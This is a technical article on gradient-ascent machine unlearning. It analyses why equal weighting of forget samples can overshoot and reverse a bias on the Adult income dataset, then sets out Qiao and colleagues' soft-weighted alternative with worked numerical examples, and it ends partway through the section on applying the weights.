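# Gradient-ascent unlearning: equal treatment of forget samples and overshoot on borderline examples

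## What gradient ascent does to a forget set

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training examples no longer affect it, without training a new model. Early work was mainly a response to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, but a model can still leak information from a record long after the company has deleted it. Researchers have since applied the same techniques to mislabelled data, dangerous knowledge and social bias.

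Gradient ascent is one of the simplest unlearning techniques. Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts an example. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the unwanted examples, and its plain form weights them all equally. Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* that equal weights are a mistake when the goal is to correct a bias. Most of the examples targeted for correction contribute little to the bias, and weighting them as heavily as the examples that contribute most can leave the model biased in the opposite direction. Whether this happens depends on how an ascent step affects individual examples and on what the person running it wants to achieve.

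### The update rule and its history

Unlearning starts by splitting the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which holds the rest. A retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Because the forget set never influenced it, researchers usually treat it as the standard for successful deletion. They look for shortcuts only because retraining a large model costs so much.

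Training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, so two retrained models will differ slightly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a formal definition from earlier work that compares probabilities. For any set of possible parameter values, the probabilities that unlearning and retraining end there must agree to within a factor of e^ε plus a small allowance δ.

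Gradient ascent makes no attempt to satisfy that definition directly. It repeats one update:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × average loss gradient over the forget set

The gradient is the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Gradient ascent adds it to the model's parameters, whereas ordinary training subtracts it. The update averages over the m forget samples, so each has a weight of 1/m. Qiao and colleagues call this hard weighting, meaning that a sample is either fully removed or fully kept. In their notation, ascent gives every forget sample a weight of −1 and every retain sample a weight of 0. Their alternative, soft weighting, allows fractional weights.

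The weight of −1 comes from influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training sample were removed. For a strictly convex loss and n training samples, removing sample j shifts the best parameters by roughly (1/n) H⁻¹ g, where g is the sample's loss gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Replacing H⁻¹ with a constant gives an ascent step, so ascent is a rough estimate of deletion that ignores curvature. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) warns that without the Hessian, the step may "over-forget" the sample and disregard the gradients of the remaining data.

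The usual repair is to add a descent term on the retain set:

new parameters = old parameters − a × retain gradient + b × forget gradient

Here a and b are separate step sizes. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues call this the gradient difference method in *Stable Forgetting* (2025), and other papers shorten the name to GradDiff. In *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026), Xiao, Li and colleagues point out that the two gradients often conflict, so the retain term only partly protects the model. The retain term also leaves the forget samples equally weighted.

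Gradient ascent entered the literature on deep networks as a baseline. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) compared against it on image classifiers in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, under the name "negative gradient". In *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) worked on the same problem without loss ascent. They either trained further with random wrong labels on the forget set, or stored the parameter change from every training batch and later subtracted the changes from batches that contained the unwanted data. They note that subtraction does not reverse training exactly, because each change depended on the parameters at that moment. If the second of three updates is subtracted, the third still reflects its influence. Gradient ascent is even further from reversing training, since it computes new gradients at the end of training. A survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj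 and colleagues (2026), *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, concludes that ascent starts a new path through parameter space and does not invert the old one.

In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) extended gradient ascent to language models by reversing the sign of the training objective on chosen passages. They unlearned 32 passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time in GPT-Neo, a family of open models. In the version with 1.3 billion parameters, the share of those tokens predicted correctly fell from 92.2% to 30.4%. Its average accuracy on nine benchmarks changed only from 49.8% to 49.7%, but its score on dialogue tasks fell from 11.5 to 8.5. Unlearning 128 passages at once damaged every model size they tried, while unlearning the same passages in four successive groups barely reduced benchmark accuracy.

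### Deletion and correction have different targets

Someone who wants to delete data and someone who wants to correct a bias may run the same update on the same forget set, but they should stop the ascent at different points.

Deletion aims to match a model retrained without the forget set, and that model often classifies the forgotten examples correctly. A classifier that has never seen a particular photograph of a cat will usually still recognise it, having learned about cats from other photographs. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that deletion should remove only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. The amount varies from sample to sample and can be measured with Feldman's memorization score, which is the probability that a model predicts the sample correctly when trained on it, minus the probability when trained without it. A cat photograph mislabelled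 "chair" scores high, because a model would not predict "chair" without having trained on that example. An ordinary cat photograph scores close to zero, so deleting it should change the model's prediction for it very little.

When Golatkar and colleagues tested forgetting 100 images from one class, retrained models misclassified 15.3% of the forgotten images in a set of celebrity faces and 19.3% in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They misclassified every forgotten image when the forget set was an entire class. In *PeriUn*, Yoo, Han and colleagues (2026) found that retrained models remained highly confident on most of the images on which the original model was most confident. The errors were mainly on images on which the original model had low confidence.

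When the goal is deletion, over-unlearning therefore means pushing a sample past the point where the retrained model would leave it, and under-unlearning means stopping short of that point. Suppose the original model gives a sample's true class a probability of 0.99 and the retrained model gives it 0.90. A probability of 0.97 after unlearning would then be under-unlearning, and 0.40 would be over-unlearning. Gradient ascent does not always overshoot. Golatkar and colleagues' negative-gradient baseline did too little, since it still classified all 100 forgotten images correctly in both collections.

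Too much forgetting can defeat the purpose of deletion. In a membership inference attack, an outsider guesses from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data, and an unusually bad prediction can reveal that the example was deleted. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) measured this with SCRUB, a method that drives a model's outputs on the forget set away from those of the original model. After SCRUB was used to remove part of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet classifier, an attacker could tell forgotten images from unseen ones with 78.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The attacker's accuracy was 65.3% against the original model and 54.0% against a retrained one, so the attempted deletion had made the images easier to identify.

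Correction targets a property of the whole model and has no such per-sample standard. One such property is demographic parity, which Qiao and colleagues measure as the absolute difference between the average predicted probabilities for two groups. If a loan model gives one group an average approval probability of 0.30 and another 0.20, under-unlearning leaves some of that 0.10 gap in place. Over-unlearning goes past equality to, for example, 0.22 and 0.26, which is called bias reversal. The metric would then fall from 0.10 to 0.04, an apparent improvement, so detecting the reversal requires the signed difference. Qiao and colleagues also use "over-unlearning" more broadly to mean lost information and poorer performance on new data, both of which can occur without reversal.

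Deleting the forget set perfectly may not correct a model's bias. A model retrained without the forget set may still be biased because the retain set carries the same bias, or it may be biased the other way because the forget set included too many examples from one side. In the second case, gradient ascent could reproduce the retrained model exactly and still overcorrect, because of the decision to remove every chosen sample in full.

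Kurmanji and colleagues use "removing bias" for cases in which the forget set's labels represent behaviour that the model should never show, rather than for closing a gap between groups. In these cases, they want the highest possible error on the forget set. By that criterion, the error on a forget sample can never be too high, and the only limit is damage to the model's performance on other data sets.

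### Equal weights, unequal pushes

The update weights each forget sample's gradient equally, but the gradients differ in size. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, equals −log p for a sample whose true class has probability p. The derivative of this loss with respect to the true-class logit is p − 1, so an ascent step pushes that logit down in proportion to 1 − p, which is almost zero when the model is nearly certain of the true class.

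With two classes, a single logit, log(p / (1 − p)), describes the prediction, which flips when the logit is zero, at p = 0.5. For a sample at p = 0.99, the logit has to fall by about 4.6 to reach the flip, and the initial push is 0.01. For a sample at p = 0.55, the logit has to fall by only 0.2, and the initial push is 0.45. The confident sample therefore has about 23 times as far to go and starts with 1/45 of the push.

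The push changes as the logit moves, so the total ascent needed to bring the logit to zero is an integral. Let z be the logit, and suppose that other samples don't affect it. Ascent lowers z at the rate 1 − p = 1 / (1 + e^z). Integrating from the starting value z₀ down to zero gives a total of z₀ + e^(z₀) − 1, measured in step size on the logit times number of steps.

| Starting probability p | Push, 1 − p | Logit distance to p = 0.5 | Ascent needed to reach p = 0.5 |
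|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 10.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 102.6 |

The sample at 0.99 needs about 240 times as much ascent to flip as the one at 0.55. When the weaker sample flips, the stronger one's probability still rounds to 0.99. If the run continues until the stronger sample also flips, the weaker one ends with a logit near −101, a probability of practically zero. This imbalance may also explain why negative gradient left Golatkar and colleagues' forgotten images untouched, since the original model had classified all of them correctly and was probably confident about most.

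Real samples do not move on their own, because they share parameters. In logistic regression the logit is a weighted sum of the sample's features, and one ascent step changes the true-class logit of sample i by

−(step size / m) × Σ (1 − p_j) × s_ij × (x_i · x_j)

The sum runs over the m forget samples j. The factor s_ij is +1 if samples i and j have the same label and −1 if they do not, and x_i · x_j is the dot product of their features, which is large when the two samples resemble each other. The term with j = i is the sample's own push, which grows with the squared length of its feature vector, and the other terms come from the rest of the forget set. A confident sample whose own push is 0.01 can therefore drop quickly if the forget set also contains many uncertain samples with similar features and the same label. Retain samples follow the same formula without a term of their own, which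 is how ascent damages them too. In a deep network the features change during the run, so the table above describes only a tendency.

### Why the update does not stop by itself

Gradient descent slows down as the model fits a sample, because the factor 1 − p shrinks as p approaches 1. Under ascent, the same factor grows towards 1 as p falls, so the samples that the model has already forgotten sufficiently get the largest updates. The loss −log p has no upper bound, so ascent has no optimum to settle at.

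Garg and colleagues prove that if the loss keeps rising without limit, a neural network's logits must too. Then either the final layer's weights grow without limit or, if that layer's inputs are unbounded, its gradients do so at some steps. Their proof covers pure ascent, but in their experiments the weights still grew excessively with a retain term added.

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in terms of probabilities. The gradient of log p is 1/p times the gradient of p, so tokens that the model has largely unlearned get more and more emphasis, which the paper identifies as the main cause of excessive unlearning. Although 1/p grows without limit as p falls and 1 − p does not, the two accounts agree. A change in the true-class logit changes p at the rate p(1 − p), and multiplying that by 1/p gives 1 − p. The push on the logit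 therefore levels off near 1 instead of fading as the token is unlearned. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can ruin a language model's general performance within tens of steps.

The person running the update has to choose when to stop. Jang and colleagues stopped once the model reproduced the target passages no better than text it had never seen, on two measures. They applied this test to the average over each group of passages, although their runs on single passages showed that some take longer to forget than others. A group can therefore pass the test even if some passages have been pushed much too far and others have hardly changed. The test also sets only an upper limit. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a score for how much of a passage an attacker could extract had to fall to 5.68% or less, and it ended at 1.9%, well below the average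 for unseen text.

Kurmanji and colleagues chose a two-sided rule for SCRUB, which they call rewinding. They save a copy of the model after every pass through the data. When the run ends, they measure the final model's error on held-out examples that resemble the forget set, then go back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to this error. In the CIFAR-10 test above, rewinding cut the attacker's accuracy from 78.0% to 58.7%. It still picks one saved copy for the entire forget set, so it corrects the average error but not the differences between samples.

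*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves that, for linear models and two-layer networks on high-dimensional data, a properly scaled ascent step yields a model that closely approximates the retrained solution on the retained data. The guarantee depends on this scaling, which the update rule does not provide.

### Two meanings of "borderline"

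Qiao and colleagues call a forget sample borderline when its influence on the bias is small. They estimate that influence as how much the fairness metric would change if the sample were left out of training. A borderline sample is therefore only slightly harmful, and the definition does not depend on how confident the model is about it.

Other papers sort samples by confidence. Yoo and colleagues identify "peripheral" samples, which lie near the decision boundary and receive a low top probability from the model. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) separates "boundary" samples, whose probability is spread over several classes, from "normal" ones, and its method moves the boundary samples across to the most similar class. Here, "boundary sample" means a sample close to the decision boundary, and "borderline sample" means one with little influence on the bias.

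In logistic regression, samples near the decision boundary tend to have more influence on the bias, so they are less likely to be borderline, despite the similar names. The size of a sample's influence is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the sample's true label, multiplied by a second factor that depends on how far the sample's features pull the parameters in a direction that affects the metric. Suppose this second factor is 2 for two loan applicants. If the model gives the first applicant's true label a probability of 0.55, the influence is 0.45 × 2 = 0.9, so this boundary sample is one of the main sources of bias. If the probability for the second applicant is 0.99, the influence is only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, so the sample is borderline even though it lies far from the boundary. A third applicant, with a probability of 0.55 and a second factor of 0.02, has an influence of 0.45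 × 0.02 = 0.009 and is both a boundary sample and borderline.

The distinction affects Qiao and colleagues' explanation of bias reversal. By definition, a borderline sample changes the bias very little when removed alone, so exact deletion of a few cannot reverse it. Reversal requires either many borderline samples whose small effects add up, or ascent that pushes their predictions well beyond where deletion would. The third applicant is at risk of this overshoot because the push of 0.45 is strong from the start. The second applicant is at little risk at first, unless similar applicants in the forget set also lower the prediction.

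## An income classifier: how removing biased samples can overshoot

Qiao and colleagues base their diagnosis on the Adult data set, a standard test for fairness methods drawn from the 1994 US census. Each record describes one person by features such as education, occupation and marital status, and a classifier predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. Gender is the sensitive attribute. Classifiers trained on these records tend to give men a higher probability of a high income than women. In *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021) attribute much of this difference to the records' use of household income, which ties high incomes to married men.

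### The parity gap and influence functions

For Adult, the demographic parity gap from the previous section is:

gap = | average ŷ for men − average ŷ for women |

Here ŷ is the predicted probability of a high income. The gap does not measure accuracy. A model that predicts 0.25 for everyone has a gap of zero, although its predictions are useless.

The direct way to find the training samples that widen the gap is to retrain the model without each one in turn. Qiao and colleagues' training set has 30,162 records, so this would take 30,162 training runs. Influence functions replace those runs with an estimate from the original model:

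change in gap without sample j ≈ (1/n) × (gradient of the gap)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_j

As in the previous section, (1/n) H⁻¹ g_j approximates how the parameters shift when sample j is removed from the training data. The gradient of the gap measures how the gap changes with each parameter, so multiplying it by the shift gives the predicted change in the gap. A sample is harmful if this value is negative, because removing it narrows the gap. Qiao and colleagues leave out the constant 1/n, which does not affect the ranking of samples. They compared their estimates with actual retraining and found correlations close to 1, but they checked only the removal of single samples.

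### Ranking samples and removing the worst

The practice they criticise comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*. Chen and colleagues mainly measure bias with counterfactuals. They change the gender in a record, keep everything else the same, and take the absolute difference between the two predictions. The average over many records is the model's bias. They then estimate each training sample's influence on that bias, rank the samples, and remove the K most harmful in one update:

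new parameters = old parameters + sum of H⁻¹ g_k over the K samples

This is hard weighting.

Chen and colleagues refined this after looking at a toy task in which a model had to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, and the colour of a digit usually gave away the answer. The most harmful training samples followed the colour pattern and the most helpful ones broke it. They therefore paired each harmful sample with a counterpart that breaks the pattern:

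new parameters = old parameters + sum of H⁻¹ (g_k − g′_k) over the K pairs

Here g′_k is the counterpart's loss gradient. The update raises the loss on the harmful sample and lowers it on the counterpart, as if the counterpart had replaced the harmful sample in the training data. For the Adult dataset, the counterpart is the same record with the gender changed and the income label kept.

Suppose a logistic regression gives a high-earning man a 0.7 probability of high income, and would give him 0.6 if his record said "female". If we ignore H⁻¹, ascent on his record alone changes the weight of each feature by −0.3 times the feature's value, including legitimate predictors such as education and occupation. Adding the paired record reduces the change for features the two records share to −0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1 times their value, while the weight for "male" still changes by −0.3. Pairing therefore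 directs most of the correction at gender, but it does not limit the total correction, and enough pairs could push the weight for "male" past neutral.

In the digit task, plain removal raised accuracy from 65.2% to 90.7% and cut the bias from 0.374 to 0.118. Pairing did slightly better, with 91.2% accuracy and a bias of 0.102. Chen and colleagues prefer a third version, which takes its pairs from a small external data set and needs no access to the training data. On Adult, this version reduced a neural network's counterfactual gender bias from 0.0195 to 0.0005, while accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.9%. In a separate test with logistic regression, their method left a counterfactual bias of only 0.0019 but a demographic parity gap of 0.144, so a correction can nearly eliminate bias on one measure and still leave substantial bias on another.

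*The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (2024) describes a larger removal, which unlearned every sample in the Adult dataset estimated to harm demographic parity. When the influence formula used the Hessian, the results were unstable, and under some settings the update failed to improve fairness while maintaining performance. A substitute for the Hessian that takes less compute worked better.

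### Leaving out one sample at a time

To find out why such removals go wrong, Qiao and colleagues trained a linear model on Adult and compared it with models each trained with one sample left out. They recorded the change in the parity gap, the loss on ordinary test data, and the loss on test data altered to fool the model. The alteration moves each test record straight towards the decision boundary and just across it, so this last loss measures robustness to attack. From the results they name three causes of over-unlearning, in their broad sense of the term.

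One cause is that changes in fairness and robustness are only weakly correlated with changes in test loss. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.11 for fairness and −0.16 for robustness. Removing a sample that widens the gap can therefore make the model's predictions worse. This explains why debiasing by removal often lowers accuracy, but not why a bias would reverse.

Qiao and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that unlearning treats borderline samples like the most harmful ones. They write that this "may cause borderline samples to be flipped to unprivileged groups" and so create the opposite bias. The phrase presumably refers to predictions, since unlearning cannot change anyone's gender. The model might start to predict a low income for a man for whom it had predicted a high one.

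They also point out that most harmful samples stay in the training data. About half of the Adult samples worsen the gap and about three quarters worsen robustness, but the existing methods they describe remove only 20% of the data. Even if every removed sample is harmful, 60% of the samples that worsen the gap and 73% of those that worsen robustness remain. This is a reason to expect removal to correct too little rather than too much.

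It is also hard to reconcile with the explanation of reversal. If half of the samples are harmful and the method removes the worst 20%, the samples whose influence is closest to zero never enter the forget set. The forget set can be full of borderline samples only if influence falls off so steeply that a small part of the worst 20% accounts for most of the bias.

### How much removal is enough

An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that influence does fall off steeply. Qiao and colleagues removed a growing share of the training samples, starting with the most harmful. Fairness and robustness improved at first, then levelled off when the share removed reached between 5% and 20%, depending on the data set. Removing more brought little further gain and continued to reduce accuracy. They chose 20% as a default because finding the best share for each data set means repeating a computationally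 intensive matrix inversion.

When the gains stop at 5%, a 20% rule removes three unnecessary samples for every useful one. This supports the complaint about borderline samples, at least for accuracy. It does not show reversal, because the absolute gap would have fallen and then risen again if removal had pushed the gap well past zero, and Qiao and colleagues report a plateau. They drew the curve using influence-function updates, which approximate deletion, rather than gradient ascent, though they say other methods behave similarly.

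Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) had already shown in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* that a correction may need few samples. They trained a small neural network on Adult and used influence estimates to approximate removing the 500 most harmful samples, a few percent of the training data. The gap on test data fell from 0.18 to 0.01. Chen and colleagues also stayed well below 20% on Adult, listing 500 samples for their method and 26,904 for the methods that retrain. The 20% rule is thus largely Qiao and colleagues' own choice, and it may cause some of the damage they attribute to hard weighting.

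### How the bias reverses

Reversal is easiest to follow with the signed gap, here the men's average minus the women's. Suppose the gap starts at 0.20. The forget set contains 100 strongly harmful samples that each add 0.001 to the gap and 1,500 borderline samples that each add 0.0001. For simplicity, assume these effects add up exactly.

| Samples removed | Signed gap | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|
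| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 strongly harmful | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The same 100 and 1,000 borderline | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same 100 and all 1,500 borderline | −0.05 | 0.05 |

After 1,100 removals the two groups have equal averages. The remaining 500 borderline samples still lower the men's average relative to the women's, so removing them opens a new gap in women's favour.

The influence estimates don't show the overshoot, because they all come from the original model, in which men had the higher average. Each of the last 500 samples still has an estimated influence of −0.0001 and still counts as harmful. Together, the estimates predict an impossible absolute gap of 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, because the linear approximation continues below zero, while the real absolute gap reaches zero and then rises.

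Sattigeri and colleagues prove that, under the linear approximation, the best choice is always to drop every sample with a harmful influence, however many there are. In practice, they found that dropping only the most influential ones worked better, which they attribute to the approximation getting worse as more samples are removed. Their algorithm therefore removes samples in order of influence, measures the actual gap on validation data after each removal, and stops when the gap no longer falls. They also note that the absolute value has no derivative at zero, but consider this unimportant because exact zeros are rare. That is reasonable for computing the gradient once, but the more serious difficulty is that the gradient changes sign when the gap crosses zero, even if the gap never equals zero exactly.

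In practice, the effects of removing samples do not add up as neatly as in the table. Pradhan and colleagues explain that summing individual influences assumes that removing one sample doesn't change the effect of any other. This assumption is tolerable when a small part of the data is removed but gets worse as that part grows, especially when the removed samples are similar. Qiao and colleagues' near-perfect correlations for single samples are therefore weak evidence of what happens when 20% of the data is removed at once.

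Pradhan and colleagues also rule out reversal by definition. They call a group of training samples a root cause of bias only if retraining without it makes the signed gap smaller but not negative. In the example above, the 100 strongly harmful samples would pass this test, but the full forget set would fail.

Gradient ascent can reverse the bias without any change to the forget set. On Adult, the harmful samples are likely to include many men with high incomes and women with low ones. Ascent makes the model worse at predicting their labels, so it lowers the predicted incomes of these men and raises the predicted incomes of these women. Because all predictions depend on the same parameters, those for similar men and women move too, and the gap closes. But the update contains no term for the gap, so it continues in the same direction after the averages meet. By then, many forget samples contribute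 larger updates, and the first predictions to flip are those for boundary samples, some of which may also be borderline.

Overshoot does not require equal weights. If the example's forget set had been 300 strongly harmful samples and no borderline ones, removing it would have taken the signed gap from 0.20 to −0.10. The gap reverses when the total correction exceeds the original gap. Equal weighting makes that total harder to control, because a large number of borderline samples adds to it unnoticed, and it reduces accuracy by removing samples that each hardly affect the gap. Qiao and colleagues' remedy therefore limits the total estimated correction as well as varying the weights.

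### What the experiments measured

Qiao and colleagues do not count how many borderline samples flip, and they plot the absolute gap, so their results cannot show whether any bias reversed. Their plots of the decision boundary do not show this either. They made those plots with influence-function updates on a subset of the training data, and they describe the effect of hard weighting there as "limited adjustments", which suggests that the boundary moved too little.

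The design of their main experiments also made a large reversal unlikely. For hard weighting, they removed the most harmful samples step by step until fairness stopped improving, which ends the process near the smallest absolute gap. Their version of gradient ascent used 15 passes to raise the loss on the forget set and 15 for ordinary training on the retain set. The step size was 0.0005 for ascent and 0.01 for descent, so the ascent steps added up to 0.0075 and the descent steps to 0.15. If the ascent update averages over the forget set, it can lower a sample's logit in the linear model by at most 0.0075 times the average absolute dot product between that sample's features and those of the forget samples. Even if this average were 20, the logit would fall by no more than 0.15, enough to flip only predictions that started between 0.50 and about 0.54.

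Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2026) published the conference version under a new title, *Beyond Binary Erasure*, but it does not supply this missing evidence. Its main figure uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, instead of Adult. Removing any one CelebA sample changes the parity gap by roughly 0.0001 or less, so closing a gap of 0.10 by exact deletion would take on the order of 1,000 samples or more. The paper still states only that borderline samples "may" flip.

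Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025) tested stronger ascent in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, with an equally weighted descent term for the retain set. They used ResNet-18 image classifiers and three kinds of bias. In CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, the bird's distance from the camera was linked to its species, and the forget set held the distant birds. In CIFAR-10, they added a red patch to half of the training images of birds, then tried to make the model forget them. In CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, which was correlated with being female. For comparison, they retrained each model without the forget set.

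| | Accuracy on forget set: original / ascent / retrained | Test accuracy: original / ascent / retrained | Change in parity gap: ascent / retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 80.7% / 37.0% / 17.7% | 78.7% / 64.4% / 63.0% | −93.8% / −94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8% / 45.3% / 14.1% | 85.5% / 78.3% / 75.7% | +9.5% / −83.3% |
| CelebA | 96.0% / 3.4% / 87.3% | 94.2% / 50.9% / 92.3% | −97.4% / +29.6% |

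By the standard of deletion, gradient ascent changed the model too little on the two datasets where the retrained model did badly on the forget set, and far too much on CelebA. On CelebA, the unlearned model misclassified almost every forget sample, while the retrained model classified most of them correctly. The original model had classified 96.0% of the forget set correctly, so at least 92% of the set must have flipped from right to wrong.

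After this mass flipping, the absolute parity gap was 97.4% smaller, so any opposite bias was tiny compared with the original. But test accuracy was 50.9% on a yes-or-no question, which is close to guessing, and a model that guesses the same way for men and women satisfies demographic parity. Aylapuram and colleagues acknowledge the "over-forgetting", yet ascent ranks first on CelebA under the combined score they propose for fairness, accuracy, privacy and other goals.

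The paper reports each fairness result as a percentage reduction from the original model, not as a signed gap, so the direction of any remaining gap is unknown. On CIFAR-10, for example, the gap grew by 9.5%. If it started at 0.100, it could have stayed in the same direction and reached 0.1095 or reversed to −0.1095. The retrained CelebA model's gap was 29.6% larger than the original's, and it too could be in either direction.

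Researchers could test the explanation in *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* by recording the signed gap on held-out data after every ascent step, along with each forget sample's prediction and its original influence on the bias. If the explanation is right, many borderline samples should flip around the time the signed gap crosses zero. To establish that these samples cause the crossing, researchers would need a second, otherwise identical run that leaves them out of the forget set. In a third run, they could keep the samples but stop when the gap reaches zero, to separate the effect of weighting from that of running too long. Comparing each sample's final prediction with that of a model retrained without the forget set would show whether ascent or the choice of forget set caused the overshoot.

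The measurements should also cover people outside the forget set. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks measure forgetting and general performance but not whether predictions shift onto related groups in the retained data. A run could close the overall gap between men and women while opening one between, say, married and unmarried women. Logistic regression on 1,000 Adult records, the smallest setting Qiao and colleagues use, would need so little compute that all of these runs could be repeated on many samples of the data.

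## Fractional weights for each sample: the soft-weighted method

Qiao and colleagues replace the forget set with a weight for every training sample. Each weight can be fractional, and either positive or negative. They set all the weights together by solving an optimisation problem with two constraints. One limits the total correction so that the predicted gap can fall to zero but not past it, and the other protects the model's general performance.

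The method first estimates how removing each sample would affect the gap and the model's ordinary loss. It then turns these estimates into weights and uses them to update the model, through gradient ascent or another unlearning algorithm.

### Solving for the weights

A weight ε makes a sample count 1 + ε times in training instead of once. A weight of 0 leaves this unchanged, −1 removes the sample, −0.75 makes it count a quarter as much, and +0.30 makes it count 1.3 times.

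For each sample i, step 1 produces two influence estimates: a_i, the predicted change in the gap if the sample were absent from training, and b_i, the predicted change in the loss on a held-out validation set. The hard-weighted method that Qiao and colleagues started from estimated only the effect on bias. They added b_i because a sample that widens the gap can still help the model predict. Influence estimates are linear, so a weight of ε_i changes the predicted gap by −ε_i a_i and the predicted loss by −ε_i b_i.

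Step 2 solves a quadratic programme, which is an optimisation problem with a squared term in its objective and linear constraints:

minimise −Σ ε_i a_i + λ Σ ε_i²

subject to −Σ ε_i a_i ≥ −Δ

and −Σ ε_i b_i ≤ 0

The first sum is the predicted change in the gap, which should be as negative as possible. The second sum penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Δ is the model's current gap, so the first constraint stops the predicted improvement from exceeding it. The last constraint, the utility condition, prevents the predicted validation loss from rising.

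The solution has a closed form with four cases, depending on which constraints affect it. If neither does, the weights are

ε_i = a_i / (2λ)

This happens when the penalty is strong enough to keep the predicted improvement below Δ, so part of the gap remains. With a weaker penalty, the solution reaches the limit on the gap, and the weights become

ε_i = Δ a_i / |a|²

where |a|² is the sum of all the squared a_i. These weights bring the predicted gap exactly to zero.

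The remaining two cases apply when such weights would raise the validation loss. In both, the solution removes the part of the weights that affects the loss, so the predicted loss does not change. If the penalty is strong, λ determines the size of the weights and some of the gap remains. If it is weaker, the limit scales the weights so that the predicted gap is zero.

Qiao and colleagues include the penalty to keep the changes in weights "infinitesimal". But λ drops out of the formula once the solution reaches the limit, so it no longer controls the size of the weights. The penalty then only selects the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that satisfy the constraints and close the predicted gap.

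The weights depend on the scale of the influence estimates, and the printed formula leaves out the factor 1/n. The omission made no difference when the estimates were only used to rank samples, but here it would make a_i n times too large and the weights n times too small, so the update would close only 1/n of the gap. Qiao and colleagues plot estimated and actual changes on the same scale, so their code presumably includes the factor.

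Qiao and colleagues' conference version, published in March 2026, adds a theorem about when fairness and general performance can improve together. If the gradients of the fairness gap and the validation loss are not parallel, some small step in parameter space lowers both. If the training samples' gradients also span the whole parameter space, some set of sample weights produces that step. The theorem assumes the convexity conditions under which influence estimates are valid, which Qiao and colleagues consider mild for a linear model, or for a network's last layer, when there are many more samples than parameters. The theorem is about predicted changes, so it does not guarantee that a correction large enough to close the whole gap will preserve accuracy.

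### An example with five samples

Suppose the gap is 0.06, and removing each of five samples would change it as follows:

| Sample | Predicted change in gap if removed | Soft weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | −0.75 |
| B | −0.03 | −0.45 |
| C | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| D | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| E | +0.02 | +0.30 |

A, B, C and D are harmful. Removing all four changes the gap by −0.10, so the signed gap is predicted to reverse from 0.06 to −0.04.

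For the soft weights, assume that λ is small enough for the solution to reach the limit and that the utility condition has no effect. The squares of the five changes add up to 0.004, so each weight is 0.06 / 0.004 = 15 times the sample's predicted change. Multiplying the weights by the changes gives a total correction of

0.0375 + 0.0135 + 0.0015 + 0.0015 + 0.006 = 0.06

and the predicted gap is zero. Any λ below about 0.033 gives the same weights.

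Other weightings also avoid the reversal:

| Weighting | Predicted signed gap | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A, B, C and D | −0.04 | 4.00 |
| Remove only A and C | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Weight A, B, C and D equally at −0.6 | 0.00 | 1.44 |
| Soft weights | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Equal weights of −0.6 close the gap as exactly as the soft weights do. The limit on the total correction therefore prevents the predicted reversal, and would do so with equal weights too. Unequal weights achieve the same result with a smaller overall change to the training data, because they put most of the change on the samples where it has the most effect.

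Soft weights also greatly reduce the role of borderline samples. A sample with a fifth of A's influence gets a fifth of A's weight, so it contributes a twenty-fifth as much to the correction. In the previous section's example, which removed 100 strongly harmful and 1,500 borderline samples, the borderline ones contributed 60% of the correction. If no other samples matter, soft weights reduce that share to 13%, with a weight of about −0.17 for each borderline sample and −1.74 for each strongly harmful one.

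A weight of −1.74 goes well beyond removal, because the sample's loss then counts −0.74 times and training pushes the model to get it wrong. The quadratic programme does not keep weights between −1 and 0, and the utility condition can push them further outside that range. In the five-sample example, if removing A would raise the validation loss by 0.01 and the other four samples had no effect on it, the earlier weights would raise the predicted loss by 0.0075, which the condition forbids. The new solution is 0 for A, −1.2 for B, −0.4 for C and D, and +0.8 for E. The predicted gap is still zero, but these weights leave A, the most harmful sample, untouched and more than remove B.

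### Using the weights in gradient ascent

For a convex model, step 3 can be a single update that uses the inverse Hessian:

new parameters = old parameters − (1/n) Σ ε_i H⁻¹ g_i

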